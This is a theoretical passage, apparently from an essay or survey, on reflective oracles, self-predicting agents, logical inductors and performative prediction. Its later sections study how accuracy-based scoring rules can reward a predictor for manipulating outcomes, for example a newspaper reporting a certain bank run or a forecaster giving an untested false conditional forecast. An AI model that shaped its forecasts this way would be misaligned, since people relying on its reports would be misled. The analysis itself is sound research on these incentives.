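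These players can work out each other's choice probabilities exactly, but players who have to learn them face a harder problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each follows Bayes' rule, chooses the best response to its beliefs, and has beliefs that contain a "grain of truth". MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes this as a nonzero prior probability for the game they are actually playing, including the other players' strategies. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

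Small classes are easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, let each strategy in the class cooperate until some round t or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who believes that the other uses one of these strategies has a best response in the same class, which is to defect shortly before the other is likely to. This class covers only one known game and very limited behaviour. The class of all computable strategies is much larger, but a best response to beliefs about all of them may not be computable.

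The strategies that machines with access to O can compute form a class that solves the grain-of-truth problem. A weighted mixture of all of them, which represents a player's uncertainty about the other players, is itself in the class. So is a best response to that mixture, because a machine can compute the value of each action to any accuracy and let O decide between actions whose values are too close to compare. Wyeth and colleagues use this to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in every computable repeated game. They say the 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein was the first to solve the problem, but did not correctly state and prove a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting.

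The result for unknown games needs a different kind of player, because one that maximises expected payoff may never try an action it believes is dangerous, and so may never learn that the action is safe. Wyeth and colleagues instead use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that world for some time, and then draws again. In every computable game, the probability that such a player is within ε of its best response tends to 1, for any ε > 0. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist, and their strategies are limit-computable if the oracle is.

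John Nachbar's impossibility theorem, one of the earlier theorems that seemed to rule out results like these, does not apply to the class of strategies that Wyeth and colleagues use. The theorem assumes, among other things, that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose actions the randomised one always takes with at least some fixed positive probability. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class violates this assumption. They number all machines and consider a strategy that, in round t, queries O about machine t at the threshold 1/2 and does the opposite of what the answer indicates. Every deterministic strategy in the class has some number t, and in round t it takes an action that this strategy has zero probability of taking.

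Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players no longer randomise. In matching pennies, they then either fail to predict each other or miss a chance to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and does not allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can complete non-halting machines so that the values of two actions become exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but the ties that players need in order to randomise then come from the oracle's choices.

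### An agent that predicts its own actions

Learning players can also be uncertain about their own future behaviour. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, combines Solomonoff induction with a search through all future actions. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI. It predicts its own later actions the same way it predicts the rest of the world, using a mixture of possible strategies weighted by how well they fit its past actions. It then chooses the current action with the highest expected payoff, given that prediction. This replaces the search over future plans, which is also the part that takes the most computation in many practical learning algorithms.

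For the agent to predict itself reliably, the strategy it follows should be one of those in the mixture. This is a fixed-point condition, because the strategy depends on the mixture. The 2023 paper assumed the condition without giving a class of strategies that meets it. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle O form such a class. The mixture is computable with O, so the value of each action is too, and O settles ties as before. The result also holds when the world uses the same oracle.

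This shows that the agent can have consistent beliefs about itself, but not that it acts well. Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI also depends on a technical condition on how the agent would act after histories it doesn't reach. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of strategies and worlds.

### Machines with limited time

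The construction has no evident counterpart for machines with limited time, which is a serious objection to it. The coin-tossing procedure lets a machine that makes two queries on average imitate any other machine, including one that runs for a trillion steps. A weak machine can therefore imitate a much stronger one, which allows equally powerful machines to predict each other. Without an oracle, such imitation is impossible in general. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems that a program can solve in t² steps have no program that solves them in t steps, so no subroutine could answer all queries about slower machines in time. One could restrict each machine to queries about faster ones, but that would rule out queries about its equals or itself.

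The game with n(2B + 1) players provides a partial answer. If a finite group of machines query only each other and make a limited number of queries, any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can find valid answers to their queries. But it must find them before the machines run, which on hard games may take far longer than running the machines. Supplying answers in advance is close to what advice does in Kosoy's reflective systems, the nearest bounded substitute for reflective oracles.

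Wyeth and colleagues argue that because limit-computable oracles exist, the theory is "at least distantly plausible" as a model of human reasoning. People have roughly equal computing power, and when they reason about each other's reasoning, they have to stop at some point. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how they stop. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* accepts that the real world contains no reflective oracles and that real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict each other. It presents the theory as a step towards understanding very intelligent systems that reason about systems like themselves.

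Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that everyone uses the same oracle critical, and they find it hard to justify for independent players. They consider it more reasonable for a single agent, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. Then they expect the convergence results to hold even if the world uses no oracle, as long as it behaves like some machine in the class. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something similar.

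## Several consistent answers, and whether accuracy rewards them

A reflective oracle gives every machine the same fixed point, but its rule doesn't determine which one. In example C, either report, 0 or 1, is correct if the predictor gives it, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than consistency. A predictor could use accuracy, choosing the report with the best expected score, but in example A it would then avoid the only correct report.

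### What decides in practice

In a logical inductor, one trader with enough money can determine which consistent answer holds. Hₙ is equivalent to "the price of Hₙ on day n is above 0.5". Suppose a designer adds a trader that buys eight shares of Hₙ at any price up to 60 cents and tapers its order to nothing at 70 cents. If the price were 60 cents or less, this trader would gain at least $3.20 in a world where Hₙ and all the earlier sentences of this kind are true. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, and the market maker gives away less than $1 over all days, so together they could not cover this gain. The price of Hₙ therefore stays above 60 cents, every Hₙ is true, and the price tends to $1 because buyers profit at any lower price.

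The new trader pays at most 70 cents for each share and gains at least 30 cents on it. Its total gain is at most $3, so it never buys more than ten shares or spends more than $7. Its possible losses are therefore bounded, so the market is still a logical inductor. A trader that sells eight shares at 40 cents or more would instead make every Hₙ false and push the price to 0.

A reflective oracle selects one equilibrium for all players at once. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose action 1, 0.5 each if both choose action 0, and nothing if they differ. The oracle's rule permits three equilibria: both players choose 1, both choose 0, or each chooses 1 with probability 1/3, which earns them 1/3 each on average. The players cannot ask the oracle for a better equilibrium.

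For a predictor that repeatedly corrects its report, the starting point decides. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein, Emery Cooper and Rubi Hudson give an example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A newspaper publishes the probability q of a run on a bank, and its readers react so that the true probability is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

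The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Between 0.1 and 0.6 the true probability is below the report, and between 0.6 and 0.9 it is above. Repeated correction therefore takes a first report of 0.59 down to 0.1 and a first report of 0.61 up to 0.9. Correct reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score doesn't distinguish them, although the difference would matter a great deal to depositors.

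Correction can also settle on the fixed point with the worse score. Suppose an oracle answers whether a machine's chance of outputting 1 is above 0.3. The machine outputs 1 with probability 0.9 if the answer is yes, and outputs 0 otherwise. If the oracle starts by answering at random, the machine outputs 1 about 45% of the time. Because this is above 0.3, each correction moves the oracle towards answering yes, and the probability ends at 0.9. The Brier score there is 0.09, while the other stable solution, a probability of 0, scores a perfect 0.

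### A bad choice that confirms itself

The five-and-ten problem shows how a consistent self-prediction can sustain a bad decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code, so it can reason about which bill it will take.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that looks for proofs about what each choice would pay and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Let S be the claim "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. The second half of S would then be true because its condition would be false. So the agent's theory proves that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, it also proves S. If the agent's search reaches this proof first, it takes the $5.

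The problem remains when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every day and estimates each payoff from a logical inductor's prices, conditional on taking that bill. A trader with a large budget can bet that taking the $10 pays nothing by buying one share of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" and selling just enough shares of "the agent takes the $10" to cover the cost. If the agent takes the $5, both kinds of share are worthless and the bet is void. If the trader holds the estimate for the $10 below $5, the agent always takes the $5 and the trader never loses. A market that predicts the agent always takes the $10 would also be consistent.

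One remedy is for the agent to explore by occasionally picking a bill at random. The trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the estimate recovers. But estimates based on random choices can mislead. Suppose yesterday's market assigned a probability to an agent taking one box today. The agent receives $1,000,000 times that probability, plus $1,000 if it takes two boxes. If yesterday's market can't predict the exploration, taking two boxes always appears to be worth $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes two, the market's probability that it will take one falls close to zero, and the payoff falls to about $1,000. An agent that reliably took one box would get about $1,000,000.

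The agent can instead explore at times that an early market could predict, and use that market's estimates for actions it is otherwise unlikely to take, but those estimates don't include what later markets have learned. Exploration of any kind also fails if exploring itself causes bad outcomes. In a problem called Troll Bridge, a troll destroys a bridge whenever an agent crosses only because it is exploring. The agent learns that crossing is disastrous and never crosses deliberately.

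Another remedy, the chicken rule, makes the agent contradict any confident prediction of its own action. Suppose the agent takes the $10 whenever the market gives "the agent takes the $5" a probability above 0.99. While the agent undervalues the $10, the quoted sentence is true exactly when its price is at most 0.99, so the rule turns a self-fulfilling question into a version of example B. The price approaches 0.99, and the agent takes the $10 about one day in a hundred, which is often enough to show that its estimate was wrong. Afterwards, the rule makes it take the $5 about one day in a hundred, which costs it an average of 5 cents a day.

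*FixDT* proposes a more direct solution, in which the agent compares the consistent beliefs about its own action and adopts the one with the highest expected payoff. This is easy with two bills, but in general the agent would have to find all the fixed points, which is at least as hard as finding one.

### When the correct report has the worst score

A predictor could also choose among reports by their expected Brier score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split this score in the same way as for questions with a fixed share p of true answers, with f(q) in place of p:

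expected score = (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

The first part is the squared error of the report, and the second is the variance of the outcome. Because f(q) now depends on the report, the predictor can also lower its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

In example A, f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q, and the squared error and variance add up to 0.25 − 0.6(q − 0.5)². This total is highest, and the score therefore worst, at the only fixed point, 0.5. A report of 1 produces a frequency of 0.9, which gives a squared error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, for a total of 0.10. This report scores better than 0.5 because it adds only a small error while reducing the variance from 0.25 to 0.09.

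| Example | Consistent reports | Reports with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, which scores 0.25 | 0 and 1, which score 0.10 |
| B | none, but an unbiased mixture close to 0.8 scores about 0.16 | just below 0.8, which score about 0.04 |
| C | 0 and 1, which score 0 | 0 and 1, which score 0 |

In example B, a constant report just below 0.8 has zero variance, so only the error of 0.2 remains. The mixture has no average error but a variance of 0.16.

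A fixed point at 0.5 is sometimes the best report. If f is a straight line with a fixed point at 0.5 and slope s, the score is 0.25 + (1 − 2s)(q − 0.5)², so 0.5 is the best report for slopes below one half and the worst for slopes above it. Fixed points elsewhere are not the best reports, even when the report has only a weak influence on the outcome. With a fixed point of 0.7 and a slope of 0.2, the best report is about 0.77, which produces a frequency of about 0.71. In the bank example, the newspaper's best report is 1, meaning that a run is certain. That report would make the probability of a run 0.946 and give an expected score of 0.054.

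### Treating the truth as given

Economists call a buyer a price-taker if the buyer treats the market price as given, even though all the purchases together determine it. A predictor is price-taking in the same sense if it judges a change of report while treating the truth as unaffected. For the Brier score, the effect of a small increase in q is proportional to

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q),

where f′ is the slope of f. A price-taking predictor considers only the first term, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. The second term measures how the report changes the outcome.

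Suppose the report in example A is 0.6, which produces a frequency of 0.58. A predictor that ignores its influence on the frequency lowers its report towards 0.58 and, after further corrections, reaches 0.5. A predictor that accounts for its influence raises its report, because reporting 0.61 lowers the expected score from 0.2440 to 0.2427, and it continues until it reaches 1.

All four constructions in the previous sections include a form of price-taking:

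- In the existence proof for reflective distributions, Q only has to describe P correctly, while P stays the same.
- Garrabrant and colleagues count a trader's profit as the difference between truth and price, at the prices the market has set. The market earns nothing by choosing prices that make sentences more predictable.
- Kosoy scores a rival program against the target that the original estimators produce.
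- The rule for reflective oracles compares each answer with the probability that results from the oracle as it stands, and involves no score at all.

These constructions therefore produce the mixture around 0.8 in example B, although a constant report of 0.79 would be more accurate. In a market, price-taking also depends on every trader being small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove for their own market model that the equilibrium prediction is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. A large trader, like the designer's in example C, can choose which fixed point the market reaches.

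A two-player game also shows the difference. The first player chooses a report p and receives p's score against q. The second chooses q and receives q's score against f(p). If they move simultaneously, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs in which p is a fixed point of f and q = p. If the second player instead moves after seeing p, the first chooses the report that scores best given the second's response. Oesterheld and colleagues connect the simultaneous game with causal decision theory and the best-scoring report with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it.

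When a predictor learns from its scores, the training method affects which reports it learns to make. A method that adjusts each report towards the observed outcome ignores the report's influence on that outcome, so it favours fixed points. A method that tries many reports and keeps those that score well favours reports that make the outcome more predictable. A designer can introduce this second kind of selection without noticing, by comparing several learning methods that ignore the report's influence and keeping the one with the best total score. The comparison favours whichever method happened to produce predictable outcomes.

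### How far a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, and every probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is p* but for which another report scores better. This can happen even when the function's slope is below 1, as in example A.

The proof starts from f(q) = q, which makes every report correct. For any p*, some other report p′ then earns a strictly higher expected score. Changing f to f(q) = (1 − α)q + αp* for a small α leaves p* as the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so p′ still scores higher than p*.

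Such cases are typical. At a fixed point, the first term of the expression above is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can have the best Brier score only if f is flat there or the report is exactly 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the distribution, this happens with probability zero for a randomly drawn smooth f. The result holds for other smooth scoring rules and for more than two outcomes.

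The size of the error depends on the strength of the influence. If the slope of f never exceeds L in either direction, the best report under the Brier score satisfies

|q − f(q)| ≤ L · |q − 0.5|,

so the error is at most L/2. The example with a slope of 0.2 reaches this bound. Under the logarithmic score the error is at most about 0.22L. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear response functions, the average distance between the best report and the resulting distribution was 0.10, and in a quarter of the cases it was above 0.138.

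For yes-or-no questions, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally everywhere, but this rule's penalty grows in proportion to e^(Kq), which limits the error of the best report to L/K. If L = 1, keeping the error to at most 0.05 takes K = 20, and the penalty for a small error is then 28 times as large near 2/3 as near 1/2. For an error of at most 0.01, it is about 17 million times as large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a small error has penalties that vary exponentially, so a predictor trained or rewarded by it would have almost no incentive to be accurate over much of the range. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all functions with a given L.

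The special rule also gives the predictor a preference among fixed points, because it rewards correct high reports more than correct low ones. The newspaper would therefore prefer a 90% chance of a bank run to a 10% chance. In general, under a strictly proper rule, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never has the highest expected score. For yes-or-no questions, the fixed point with the highest expected score is always the one with the highest or lowest probability.

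*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation. It also constructed a simple class of rules that prevents manipulation in a model with particular forms of influence. The impossibility result for three outcomes, by contrast, covers every response function up to a given strength.

### Forecasts that depend on the reaction

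If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's reaction, the forecaster can predict the outcome of each possible reaction separately. In a Covid-19 example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers order social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above 1/2, and there are many infections exactly when they don't order it. No single probability is correct. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Publishing this pair of forecasts may affect which policy the policymakers choose, but not what happens under either one.

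This solution doesn't carry over to example B, where the truth of the sentence depends directly on the report. The predictor would have to make its forecast conditional on the report, with the sentence true if the report is below 0.8 and false otherwise. This correctly describes f, but it doesn't determine what the predictor should report.

Even when conditional forecasts ensure that a consistent forecast exists, the usual scores may not reward honesty. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 under action 0 and 0.25 under action 1, and a decision-maker picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks action 0, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for action 0 and still reports 0.25 for action 1, the decision-maker picks action 1, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The false forecast is never tested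 because action 0 isn't taken, as in the five-and-ten problem. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule avoids this in general, even when the response to each action doesn't depend on the forecast.

They also offer a way to remove the variance from the score. If the same forecast applies to several outcomes, one can estimate their variance and subtract it. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1, their method scores a report q as

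(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q).

The expected value is (f(q) − q)², since the outcomes are independent and each has frequency f(q). In example A this equals 0.04(q − 0.5)², so 0.5 becomes the best report. A predictor could apply this method to the version with digits of π by giving the same report for two separate stretches of digits. The method doesn't help with example B, where there is no variance to subtract because the report determines the truth value.

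The decision-maker can also choose randomly among all the actions, which tests every conditional forecast but sometimes means taking a bad action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. To see why this can help, suppose two predictors answer a version of example A in which the frequency depends on the average of their reports. Each is scored by the difference between their Brier scores, so the outcome's variance, which affects both equally, cancels. If both report 0.5 and one moves away by d, its own squared error becomes 0.36d² and its rival's becomes 0.16d², so moving leaves it with a worse score than its rival.

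### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers study the same distinction for models whose predictions change the data. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called such predictions performative and defined two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model does better when each is judged on the data it produces. For a single probability and a strictly proper score, a report is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. In example A, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal.

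Perdomo (2025) returns to the question that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani answered for continuous responses. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, he shows that an efficient learner can find a calibrated randomised predictor even if the response is discontinuous. The learner runs an online calibration algorithm and turns its successive forecasts into one randomised predictor. After n observations, the remaining bias is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

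The result depends on which tests the predictor has to pass. In example B, it can pass continuous tests, as the defensive forecaster does, but not a test that jumps at 0.8.

Perdomo also shows that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the highest expected squared error of all predictors. In Example A, for instance, the report of 0.5 is correct, but every other report would score better because it would make the outcome less variable. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, relates this to Oesterheld and colleagues' finding that a perfect prediction can have an arbitrarily bad score.

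Repeated retraining finds a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining can fail as soon as a standard measure of this influence reaches 1, and examines whether stable models then become hard to find by any method. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite recent results showing that finding a deterministic stable model is PPAD-hard in general. They avoid this obstacle by randomising, and prove that every no-regret algorithm converges to a stable mixture of models, however the data respond.

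Regret measures how much better the best alternative would have done on the outcomes that occurred. It is therefore a price-taking standard, and it can rank predictors in the opposite order from accuracy. In example B, a predictor that always reports 0.79 scores about 0.04 a day. All its sentences are true, so a report of 1 would have scored 0 on the same outcomes, and its regret is about 0.04 a day. The mixture around 0.8 has a worse score, 0.16 a day, but its regret is close to zero, because four in five of its sentences are true and no constant report would have done noticeably better on them.

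Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the alternative has access to the frequency that each report produces. Under this comparison, a learner scored by a strictly proper rule has no long-run regret only if its average prediction error goes to zero. No predictor can achieve this in example B, where every report is off by more than 0.2.

### Whether accuracy can favour incoherent beliefs

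Philosophers have had a similar dispute about credences, or degrees of belief. Many justify the probability axioms by accuracy. For any credences that violate the axioms, some credences that satisfy them have a better Brier score whatever the truth is. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argues that this justification fails for beliefs about oneself.

Let Z be equivalent to "my credence in Z is below 0.5", and suppose a person has credence x in Z and y in its negation. If x is at least 0.5, Z is false and the total Brier score is x² + (1 − y)². The best choice in this case is x = 0.5 and y = 1, which scores 0.25. If x is below 0.5, Z is true and the total is (1 − x)² + y², which is always above 0.25. The most accurate credences are therefore 0.5 in Z and 1 in its negation, but these violate the probability axioms, which require the two to add up to 1. The best coherent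 choice is 0.5 for both, which scores 0.5.

The calculation is correct, so the dispute is about the premise that a rational person should have whatever credences would turn out most accurate. Hilary Greaves (2013) had described a case that makes this premise look doubtful. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come outside with probability 1 − c/2, where c is her credence that the first child is there. If c is 1, each of the ten comes outside with probability 1/2, and her best total Brier score is 2.5, where lower is better. If c is 0, all ten come outside, so she can be certain that each of them will, and her total score is 1. Caie's premise therefore seems to require Emily to give credence 0 to a child she can see, because that makes her credences more accurate overall.

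Catrin Campbell-Moore (2015) replied that Caie's standard has further consequences that are hard to accept. One appears when "not not Z" is added to the example. Z is false at Caie's solution, so the most accurate credence in "not not Z" is 0, while the credence in Z remains 0.5. A person who followed the standard would have different credences in two obviously equivalent sentences.

The usual accuracy argument still works if we hold the truth fixed when comparing credences. Compare Caie's solution, 0.5 and 1, with the coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75. If Z is false, the coherent pair scores 0.125 and Caie's scores 0.25. If Z is true, the scores are 1.125 and 1.25, so the coherent pair is better either way. But a person who switched to the coherent pair would make Z true and end up with 1.125 instead of 0.25. Caie counts this effect, which the usual argument ignores. The same disagreement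 arises between the constant report of 0.79 and the mixture around 0.8.

Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein defend the price-taking side in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019). They argue that beliefs should fit the world, whereas acts should change it, so a belief is no better for making the world easier to describe. This explains why Emily should believe what she sees. It helps less with Z because, as in example B, a person who knows their own credences exactly can't find coherent ones that fit.

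The credence in Caie's solution doesn't match Z's truth value either. A person who is certain that Z is false but has credence 0.5 in it can see that a credence of 0 would be more accurate if Z stayed false. Their only reason to keep it at 0.5 is knowing that lowering it would make Z true.

A coherent person can have stable credences in Z by being slightly unsure of their own credences, as in a reflective distribution. Such a person has credence 0.5 in Z and also credence 0.5 that their credence in Z is below 0.5. Because they consider Z as likely to be true as false, they expect credences of 0.5 in both Z and its negation to score best. Caie would instead give up coherence to keep exact self-knowledge.
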